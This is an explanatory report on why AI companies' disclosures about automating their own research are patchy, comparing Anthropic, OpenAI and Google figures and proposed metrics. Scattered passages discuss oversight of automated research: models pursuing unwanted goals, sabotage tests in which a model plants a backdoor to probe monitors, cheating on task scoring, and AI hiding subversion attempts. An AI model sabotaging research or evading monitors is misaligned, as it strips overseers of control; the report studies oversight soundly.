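# Why AI companies' disclosures about automating their own research are scattered and incomplete

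## What automation data is and why outsiders want it

AI research automation is any use of AI that speeds up the research and engineering that improves AI systems. It ranges from a programmer accepting a suggested line of code to a hypothetical company whose models design, train and test their own successors without supervision. Frontier AI companies, the few firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models, already work somewhere between those points. Outsiders can't easily tell where, because nearly all the evidence is in the companies' own records and becomes public only when a company publishes it.

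An automation metric is a figure meant to show how much AI research AI does, or what effect that has. A familiar example is the share of a company's new code that AI wrote. These figures depend on what counts as AI research, and the main sources define it differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes only work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes research on safety and security. A company that claims AI does a third of its research could be using either definition.

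Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build better ones in turn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve it for AI that carries out the whole process autonomously.

### One turn of the research cycle

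Suppose a team wants its next model to be better at mathematics. Its work goes through roughly the stages that Chan and colleagues describe, which build on Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024).

The team has to choose a question, such as whether more worked proofs in the training data would help. A model can propose and rank ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. This step leaves behind chat logs and planning documents, but they are weak evidence because a researcher who got an idea from a conversation with a model may never write down where it came from.

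Next comes the design: which data, which comparison, what would count as success. Models can produce material for this in bulk. An employee of a frontier company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model practises for reward. He could not have made nearly so many by himself. Here the trace is concrete, in the form of dated files and the logs of the agents that made them. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools as it goes.)

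Writing code leaves the best records. A version-control system stores who made each change to a shared codebase, and a company can tag the changes that came from an agent. The tags are imperfect because people and models often write a piece of code together. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* acknowledges in a footnote that the company's attribution system has gaps.

Then the team runs the experiment on a cluster of machines. Somebody has to divide the job among the machines, watch for failures, and restart whatever fails. An agent could do some of the watching and restarting, though data on how well agents do this is limited. The cluster's logs record who or what launched each job and how much computing power (compute) it used. Permission settings show whether an agent is allowed to start a training run without approval.

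After an experiment, a model can plot the results, compare runs and draft an interpretation. Errors in that analysis may surface weeks later. Chan and colleagues want companies to count these errors and record when each was found and whether a human had reviewed the work.

Finally, someone decides whether to scale the idea up, drop it or ask a new question. The approval record has a person's name on it even if a model wrote the memo and recommended the choice, so Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short questionnaire about AI involvement to the sign-off for major decisions.

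The research organisation Epoch AI divides the work much more finely. Its *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a human supervises and approves. Epoch staff based the ratings on their own judgement and call them quite subjective. Anthropic adopted the scale for an index it published in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records such as Slack messages.

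### Four kinds of data, and an invented company

Records of this sort fall into four groups:

- **Inputs** are what a company puts into research: compute, spending, headcount.
- **Usage** is how much of the work passes through AI, for example agent hours or the share of code.
- **Outcomes** are how that work turns out: how often agents succeed, how often a human has to step in.
- **Effects** are changes in the pace at which the company's models improve.

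A company can score high on one measure of automation and low on another. Suppose a typical experiment at an invented company, Larch, takes 20 working days: 2 to choose and design it, 8 to write the code, 7 to run it, and 3 to analyse the results and decide what to do next. A year later, agents write 90% of the code and the writing takes 1 day, but staff spend 2 days reviewing that code. The experiment now takes 2 + 1 + 2 + 7 + 3 = 15 days. The share of code written by agents has risen from almost nothing to 90%, and the writing is eight times faster, but Larch gets through an experiment only a third faster (20/15 ≈ 1.33). This assumes that Larch has spare computing capacity. If its cluster was already full, finished code waits in a queue, Larch completes as many experiments a month as before, and its models may improve no faster.

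Larch's inputs would mislead an outsider too. Compute rose from 60% to 75% of its research budget that year because of one very large training run, but the increase looks like machines replacing people. Chan and colleagues list that confounder, along with changes in the price of compute. They add that headcount can hold steady or grow while automation advances, because people become more valuable as long as some human task slows the rest. Larch's outcome data would also mislead, since its agents succeed at 95% of their tasks partly because staff give them the easy ones.

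The opposite mismatch is also possible. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human bottleneck might speed up progress dramatically but change the metrics only slightly. Suppose the agents later learn to pick which experiments are worth running, a job that used to take a few senior people an hour a week. The pace of improvement could double while agent hours barely change.

Uplift is how many times more productive a person is with AI than without it on a given kind of work. Larch's programmers have an uplift of 8 on writing code, or about 2.7 if the days spent on review are included. Acceleration is how many times faster a company's models improve than in an earlier reference period. If Larch's models improve in proportion to the number of experiments it finishes, its acceleration is at most about 1.3, and exactly 1 if the cluster was full.

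*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws the same distinction. Its measure is close to uplift: AI speeds up research labour five times if it is as useful to the company as having its employees work five times faster. This does not necessarily make research five times faster, because research also depends on compute. In the comments, the author adds that compute limits progress more as labour speeds up, so the fourth doubling of labour speed accelerates research less than the first.

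Anthropic has run into Larch's review problem in practice. As its staff pushed more code, human code review became a new bottleneck. Anthropic describes this as a sign of Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. Acceleration can also happen without automation, since a company that buys more compute or finds better data will improve its models faster.

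### Why it matters to people outside

Toner and colleagues say growing automation could raise the risks to society because humans may oversee AI research less well and may have less time to react to what it produces.

On oversight, they note that researchers already struggle to fully understand the outputs of today's systems. Automated research would probably produce fewer results that a human can follow and leave less time for review, while competition pushes companies to move fast. Staff could then miss a harmful property of a model. Several workshop participants raised the more speculative possibility that a model with unwanted goals might use the research process to pursue them.

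Automation may not make oversight worse. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap", and they think automation could narrow it. Agents leave extensive logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and researchers who no longer write code have more time for checking. But the company may use that time to make models more capable instead. General argument can't settle which of these happens, because it depends on the company.

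One worry is that automated research would give lawmakers, independent researchers and the public less time to notice and respond to a new capability, such as skill at cyberattacks. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them. If progress speeds up, the gap between the best internal model and the best public one may grow. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which an enormous acceleration happens in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. It would not be enough for a company to say that it has not automated everything, because research could accelerate substantially before full automation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that a risk argument by Anthropic had missed this possibility.

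By the workshop's own account, the data would settle less than one might hope. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced systems or a plateau, and both camps could explain away contrary evidence. Those expecting a plateau could treat each newly automated task as one of the easy ones, while those expecting rapid progress could blame each remaining weakness on poor software tools. Participants still agreed that the data would be highly valuable. I think it would be useful whichever camp is right about the long run, because a government deciding whether to require human review of AI-written code needs to know whether review is keeping up.

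### Why public benchmarks cannot replace it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real codebase and bug report and checks whether the model's fix passes the project's tests. Outsiders can run benchmarks on any released model without the company's help, so benchmarks would be a convenient substitute for internal data.

Benchmark scores show what a model can do in a test, but the open question is how much it changes a company's research. Anthropic itself writes that public benchmarks "can't reveal the impact" of AI on the speed of AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from within companies. A model can score well on benchmarks without speeding up work. Toner and colleagues cite a trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues, run with early-2025 tools, as evidence that AI can even slow developers down in some cases.

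Benchmarks also cover research incompletely, because vague goals, long projects and coordination among people are hard to score. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with running five projects at once, across a million lines of code and without a clear criterion of success. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks in levels, from engineering through experiments and ideation to strategy and leadership, and they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Building such benchmarks would require realistic environments, including codebases and records of past experiments. Companies keep theirs private, and public ones may already be in a model's training data, which would spoil the test.

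Benchmarks also stop showing improvement once models saturate them, meaning that the models score about as high as the test allows. According to Anthropic, models went from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench to saturating it within two years.

### Where the data comes out

Companies can release automation data in several ways, which differ in who reads the data and who can check it. A company has the most freedom when it posts on its own website, because it chooses the measure, the period and the date. Anthropic did this in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, capabilities and safeguards. It sometimes includes evidence from staff. For the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic surveyed employees on whether the model could completely automate a junior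 researcher. A risk report is a periodic document in which a company argues how large the risks from its models are, and it may have a private version and a redacted public one.

Investors have their own sources of information. On an earnings call, where executives discuss quarterly results, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported what share of code was AI-generated. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must also issue a prospectus describing its business and its risks, and can be held legally liable for misleading statements in it.

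Confidential filings go to a government and are not published. US companies can already share information privately with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, through voluntary partnerships. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly releasing only industry-wide totals. Anthropic plans to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff.

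### CSET's indicators and its diagnosis

CSET held its closed-door, day-and-a-half workshop in July 2025 and published the report in January 2026. The participants came from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. They included Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical essay *AI as Normal Technology*, so the workshop's list of indicators did not depend on one camp's forecast.

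Seven of the indicators concern what happens inside companies. The report marks some as especially feasible to collect now and some as especially valuable. The column that sorts them into the four kinds of data is an addition to the report's list.

| Indicator inside the company | Example | Kind of data | CSET's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of R&D spending | Compute for AI-designed against human-designed experiments | Inputs | None |
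| R&D employment patterns | Laying off junior engineers while hiring scientists | Inputs | None |
| Size and sophistication of delegated tasks | How often humans review or intervene | Usage, outcomes | Valuable |
| Tasks involved in AI R&D | Whether people keep finding new work that AI cannot do | Usage | None |
| Gap between internal and released models | How far the model in internal use is ahead of the public one | Effects | Feasible |
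| Measurements of AI R&D progress | Compute needed to reach a fixed level of training performance | Effects | Feasible, valuable |
| Researchers' impressions | Accounts of where research still needs human input | Usage, outcomes | Feasible, valuable |

Spending and employment have no mark, which is odd given that Chan and colleagues consider headcount and compute's share of spending relatively easy to track, since companies already keep the records.

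Toner and colleagues found that anyone who wants empirical evidence relies heavily on voluntary releases, which tend to be "patchy". They offer three reasons for this, based on expert judgement from before Anthropic's posts of June and September 2026. All three could be true at once, but each would lead us to expect different figures to be missing.

One reason disclosures are scattered and incomplete is that companies often lack incentives to put significant resources into collecting the information, and many of the indicators are harder to evaluate and disclose than a benchmark score. If this is the main cause, companies should more readily disclose figures they already hold for their own purposes, and most gaps should be in areas where they would have to build new ways of measuring.

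Companies may also withhold automation data because it is sensitive, commercially or otherwise. The details of how a company uses its models in its research could be important to its competitive advantage, and the loss it suffers when competitors learn from what it publishes is called a proprietary cost. If this explanation is right, a company may well have the figures, but it is likely to hold back those a rival could use and to be more willing to show them to a regulator or an evaluator bound to secrecy.

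Toner and colleagues also suggest that companies may have incentives to share information selectively, for example to support a story that attracts investment. A company is disclosing selectively in this sense if it is more likely to publish flattering figures than unflattering ones that take as much effort to produce and would help a rival equally.

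## What the companies have published so far

Testing those three explanations requires knowing what figures the companies have published and how they produced them. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a detailed set of measurements from inside their research organisations. Google has reported from time to time what share of its code is written by AI. The other figures below come from single remarks by executives.

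### Anthropic's code, survey and test results

The best-known figure in Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* is that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production. The company considers 80% conservative because its attribution system has gaps and the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated files that no human wrote.

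Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The opening of the post gives the same multiple but uses the years "from 2021-2025" as the baseline. The two statements agree if that period stops at the start of 2025. If it includes 2025, they conflict, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose in 2025, so the five-year average is higher than the 2024 level. For example, if output in 2025 was double the earlier rate, the average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and an eightfold rise on 2024 would be only a 6.7-fold rise on the average. Anthropic says the multiple almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

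In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees across its research teams how much more they produced with the model Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The survey sensibly asked only about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same work. Counting that as four years of extra output would greatly overstate the uplift, because nobody was going to spend four years on it.

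Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gave a much lower figure. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company believed AI had sped up its internal AI research significantly but had not yet doubled its speed. So within a few months one company reported eight times the code, four times the output and less than twice the research speed. These figures can all be true, because an engineer can merge far more lines without finishing eight times as many projects, and research has to wait for compute and review however quickly people work. But an outsider who used the code figure to estimate research speed would have overestimated it by a factor of more than four.

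Anthropic also uses a Claude model to judge whether its agents' sessions succeed. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates the same job would have taken a person two to three days.

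The post also reports several experiments. In one, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating these results as speedups of real training, since they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

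Another Anthropic experiment tested judgement. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real sessions at which a researcher had chosen badly and gone off on a detour. It gave Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that knew how the session ended compared each answer with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the human's choice was strong, the models won only about 20%. If a researcher's decisions were an even mix of the two kinds, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would win roughly 42% of the comparisons overall, and it would win fewer against a better researcher.

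The most ambitious experiment gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

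### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

None of the June figures covers research as a whole. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype intended to do so, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

Economists use O*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks, to study which work AI may change. Its task descriptions are too broad for studying AI research. The first task in its entry for computer and information research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI wrote a more detailed list with six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Running,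 for example, is divided into monitoring training runs, keeping the hardware working, and keeping models available to users. Epoch's staff split up a task when its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times.

They also acknowledge that the list could become obsolete. It describes how humans do research, and AI systems may make progress in completely different ways. For example, AI systems may never need to write a memo summarising key takeaways if they can pass information to one another in some other way.

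Anthropic calls the six levels of Epoch's scale AL0 to AL5. At AL1, AI is occasionally convenient for looking something up or polishing a write-up. At AL2, it speeds up parts of a task while a person drives the work and reviews everything. The 26% depends on the line between AL3, where AI collaborates under close direction, and AL4, where it leads. 吕 (2026) relays Anthropic's example of AL4 in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, fixes any other problems that come up, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation.

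Epoch's staff had rated tasks in general, whereas Anthropic rated the work documented in its internal records, and notes that it used its own models to do so. Mint reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. None of the measured work was at AL5, the fully autonomous level.

A rater has to decide where collaborating ends and leading begins. If the engineer in the pipeline example had read the logs herself and told Claude which file to repair, the work would probably be AL3, but many cases fall in between, such as when an engineer offers one hint halfway through. If a tenth of all the work could reasonably be rated either way, raters using the same records could reach figures up to ten percentage points apart. 吕 reports that Anthropic concedes the boundary is subjective and that comparing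 companies would require a common method and outside verification. A few borderline cases could not explain the rise from under 1% to 26%, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

Anthropic also reported with the index that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, which works out at more than 20,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. These figures show the scale of the monitoring but not its accuracy, because an outsider can't tell how many harmful actions both systems missed.

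In a sample week, 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Within the AI-driven part of that research, the share was about 12%. Ghaffary, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported these figures as 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources going to "safety monitoring". Mint and 吕 both describe them more narrowly, as shares of research compute, and say the compute went to safety work generally.

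The two percentages also imply that AI-driven work uses at most half of research compute. Safety takes up 12% of the compute in AI-driven work, so if that work used more than half of the total, its safety research alone would exceed the 6% that goes to safety overall. If human-driven research used 3% of its compute for safety, the AI-driven share would be a third. Both estimates assume that Anthropic counted AI-driven research as part of the total, and one week in July may not be typical.

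### OpenAI's view of its own researchers

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September, eleven days before Anthropic's index. The company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

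Most of the numbers describe usage. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 a day of inference, the computation a model performs when it runs. At the 90th percentile the figure was above $7,000. OpenAI calculated both figures at the API prices it charges outside developers, so its own costs may be quite different. The investor Tunguz puts the median in late March at $14 a day, which would mean it rose about fortyfold in under five months. Some of that rise must reflect researchers delegating more. But the dollar figure also goes up when a researcher switches to a more expensive model or an agent spends all night on a failed attempt.

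By the same date, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A workday here is eight hours, so agents ran for a total of about 25 hours for each day a person worked. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The ratio compares only hours, not what was accomplished in them, so it doesn't show that agents do three quarters of the research.

OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its usage data covers most but not all of the tools they use. It also reports the number of experiments per "active experimenter", a narrower group. In August 2026 that number was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's available compute had also grown significantly,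 and OpenAI doesn't claim to have separated the effects of the two.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's categories to find out what researchers use agents for. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and high-level planning remained a very small share throughout. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes, and planning takes few of them. An agent might use a few hundred tokens to recommend cancelling an experiment and a few hundred thousand to write the code for one, so the token count would barely change if important decisions shifted to AI.

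Some of the most persuasive evidence in the post is incidental. Researchers are posting less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting had fewer visitors in 2026, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have gone. People don't stop asking colleagues for help just to improve a metric, though better infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions.

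An AI classifier judged whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a human would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI claims to have an automated intern that can do tasks of a few days, so it would be useful to know how much help the agents needed with those.

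The post also includes unusual information about compute. On 7 August, after early signs that its new model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted where the model could run. Over the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. OpenAI doesn't state what share Astra-class models had before this fall, but the figures imply roughly a quarter of the allocation in the workloads it analysed. For every 100 units allocated to Astra-class models, 59 were lost and other models gained 50. If 50 is 17.2% of the other models' earlier allocation, that allocation was about 290. OpenAI concludes that compute shifts to other uses when a company restricts one model.

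### Google and other developers

Google's main figure is the share of its new code that AI generates. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that this was more than a quarter, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted the code. Google later reported 50% and, in 2026, 75%. The figure covers new code across the whole company, so most of that code may have nothing to do with AI research.

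The reported share of code also depends on what counts as AI-written. In a June 2024 blog post, Google's researchers divided the characters that programmers had accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones typed by hand, excluding pasted text. This gave a share of 50%, four months before Pichai gave investors a figure of about half that size. In June 2025, when the code share was above 30%, Pichai said in a podcast interview that AI had raised Google's engineering velocity by about 10%.

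Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at a Meta conference in April 2025 that perhaps 20 to 30% of the code in the company's repositories was written by software. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted at the same event that AI might do half of the development within a year. Both remarks were impromptu, and neither man explained how he arrived at his figure.

When 吕 looked at the rest of the industry in September 2026, the examples were achievements rather than measurements. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, had said the day before that an agent running on its GLM-5.3 model did most of the work of deploying a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on Chinese-made chips in two weeks. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit design that Google built into the next generation of its AI chips. If the companies' accounts are accurate, both are real contributions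 by AI to AI development, but one successful project doesn't show how much of the other work AI does.

### Why the entries do not line up

| Company | Figure | Date | What it measures | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged to production that Claude wrote | Company attribution system |
| Anthropic | 8× | Q2 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day, against 2024 | Company records |
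| Anthropic | About 4× | March 2026 | Output with Mythos Preview against no AI, median answer | 130 research staff, about themselves |
| Anthropic | 76% | May 2026 | Success on the most open-ended tasks, without corrections | A Claude judge |
| Anthropic | Under 2× | August 2026 | Speed of internal research, against no AI | Company judgement |
| Anthropic | 26% | August 2026 | AI R&D work at AL4 | Anthropic's models, from work records |
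| Anthropic | About 30,000 | August 2026 | Agents active at once on one internal platform | Company records |
| Anthropic | 6% and 12% | 13–20 July 2026 | Safety's share of compute for all AI R&D and for AI-driven AI R&D | Company records |
| OpenAI | Over $600 a day | Mid-August 2026 | Inference used by the median member of the research organisation, at API prices | Company records |
| OpenAI | 3.1 | Mid-August 2026 | Agent-workdays per human workday | Company records |
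| OpenAI | Over half | Six months before the September post | Successful 4–8 hour tasks with at least one intervention | An AI classifier |
| Google | 25%, 50%, 75% | October 2024 to 2026 | New code across the company that AI generated and engineers accepted | Company |
| Microsoft | 20–30% | April 2025 | Code in some repositories | Chief executive's estimate |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's success rates are not directly comparable, even though both companies had an AI system judge whether agents completed real tasks for their own staff. Suppose each company's agents attempted the same 100 tasks and finished 50 unaided and another 25 after a human corrected them, while 15 failed and 10 had uncertain outcomes. Anthropic counts only clear successes without corrections, so it would report 50%. OpenAI's successes can include interventions, and it leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so it would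 report 75 out of 90, or 83%, for the same performance.

Figures for the share of code written by AI have the same problem, even within one company. Suppose staff and agents together write 1,000 lines, of which 400 go into production and 600 are scripts and experiments. If AI writes 320 of the production lines and 570 of the others, the company can truthfully claim 80% of production code or 89% of all code, much like the two figures that have come out of Anthropic. Setting either Anthropic figure beside Google's 75% would compare an AI developer with a company that also maintains a search engine, a video site and a phone operating system.

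Anthropic and OpenAI both used Epoch AI's work in September, but they used different parts of it and so don't share a common measure. Anthropic used the scale for how much AI does, and OpenAI used the categories for kinds of work. OpenAI's token counts can't be converted into levels on the scale Anthropic used, since an agent can produce the same amount of code under close direction (AL3) as when it leads (AL4).

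### What nobody reports regularly

The broadest check on the record is *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, from the research institute RAND. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in October that no company, from the frontier developers to the leading hardware vendors, systematically reported the share of its research that is automated, the compute used for AI-directed experiments, or how far improvements in models trace back to ideas from AI. They add that several frontier companies say AI generates most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

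Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies known to have published detailed automation measurements since the beginning of September 2026. The single remarks from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Zhipu are far less detailed. However, Sarma and colleagues were looking for systematic reporting, so a company such as xAI or a Chinese developer other than Zhipu could still have released an isolated figure.

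Anthropic's index is a first step toward measuring the share of research that is automated. Mint reports that the company plans to publish its new metrics regularly. OpenAI also plans to keep reporting but has set no timetable. It expects to change its approach as its methods improve, which may make later figures hard to compare with the first ones.

Figures on compute for AI-directed experiments are harder to find. The upper limit of one half implied by Anthropic's safety percentages covers one week at one company, and it includes all AI-driven research, not just experiments. OpenAI's agent hours measure how long agents run, so an agent that spends ten minutes launching a huge training job would barely affect them.

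The largest gap in the disclosures concerns where ideas come from, because that question bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. If AI wrote every line of code but people supplied every idea that made the models better, progress would still depend on those people. Anthropic's test of next steps and OpenAI's count of planning tokens provide related evidence, but neither shows whether a person or an AI thought of a given improvement in a released model. A company could try to find out by listing the ten changes that most improved its latest model and looking up who or what first proposed each one.

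Some evidence remains unpublished. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

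## The view that the figures are too costly and uncertain to produce

The first explanation for the gaps is that good figures are hard to produce. OpenAI makes this case in the methods appendix to its September post. Some indicators, such as the amount of code its research teams generate, are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because their relationship to research progress is uncertain. An agent's success rate on real research work might be more informative, but OpenAI calls such measures "complex to develop and validate". OpenAI adds that its researchers' tools are changing rapidly, which makes measurement harder.

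The CSET workshop report also cited weak incentives, which are a different problem from being unable to measure. A company that sees no reason to pay for measurement could start soon if it had one, but no amount of pressure can make a company publish figures it has no way to produce.

### What fourteen metrics would take to collect

The most detailed guide to the work involved is Chan and colleagues' March 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It proposes fourteen metrics in four groups and rates how feasible each one is.

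Five of the metrics come from experiments on models. Engineers can run benchmarks and tests for misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task's scoring, on each new model, and several companies already do so for their system cards. Comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks is harder because the company must pay people with scarce skills to take part. To test whether a company would catch a model sabotaging its research, engineers have to build a sealed copy of its research systems, instruct a model to corrupt an experiment or plant a backdoor, and count how often the monitors detect it. Compute efficiency is how much less compute a company needs this year than last to reach a fixed score, and measuring it precisely may require training extra models that the company will never use.

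All of these measures can mislead. Anthropic describes a benchmark in which a model reproduces a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. Instructing a model to commit sabotage tests whether the monitors work, but doesn't show how often a model would try it unprompted. Compute efficiency can improve because of better data or larger training runs, even if automation contributes nothing.

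Two of the metrics rely on researchers' own reports. The first is a regular survey in which staff say how many hours a week AI saves them on each kind of task, or how far it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. The second covers high-stakes decisions. The people approving a large training run, for example, would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made the recommendation they followed. Someone first has to decide which decisions count as high-stakes, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's part in them to protect their reputations. Surveys can also miss automation once it is complete, because people stop thinking of the task as part of their job and no longer report any gain from it.

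Three metrics require companies to monitor the work itself. To track researchers' time, a company would have to write software that monitors their screens and uses AI to sort their day into activities such as writing code, prompting a model and reviewing its output. It would also have to persuade staff to accept the software, which would miss the thinking they do away from their screens. Counting defects in AI's work requires a system that tags which parts of each output AI produced, and quality checks designed for human mistakes may not catch a model's. Counting incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert real research requires monitoring that can take a lot of engineering and compute. If that count fell, it could be because AI systems were behaving better or because they were hiding their attempts better.

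The remaining four use information that companies mostly already have. Human resources knows how many researchers each team has, and finance can work out how much of the research budget is spent on compute. The cluster's operators know how much compute each job used, although the company would have to classify the jobs by purpose. Teams that run agents have decided what those agents may do without approval, but somebody would have to collect these decisions into one list. The list would be misleading if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

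| Group | Metric | How often | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Benchmarks of AI research tasks | Each new model | High |
| Experimental | People, AI and mixed teams compared | Occasional trial | Moderate |
| Experimental | Whether monitors catch a saboteur | Each new model | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Tests for misbehaviour | Each new model | High |
| Experimental | Compute efficiency | Yearly | Moderate to high |
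| Survey | Staff views on productivity | Regular survey | High |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Each decision | Low to moderate |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time | Continuous | Moderate |
| Operational | Defects in AI's work | Regular sample | Low to moderate |
| Operational | Subversion incidents | Continuous | Low to moderate |
| Organisational | Headcount and performance | Quarterly | Moderate to high |
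| Organisational | Compute by activity | Quarterly | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Compute's share of research spending | Quarterly | High |
| Organisational | What agents may do without approval | Regular update | Moderate to high |

The feasibility ratings come from Chan and colleagues, who don't set a reporting interval for every metric. The quarterly and per-model entries therefore follow the usual schedules of company accounts and model releases.

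Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of eight of the fourteen measures as high or moderate to high, and none as simply low. The four lowest-rated measures all concern oversight, so cost is a more convincing explanation for gaps there than elsewhere. Yet the paper lists one of those four, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, among the most feasible starting points, although it rates that measure no higher than the other three.

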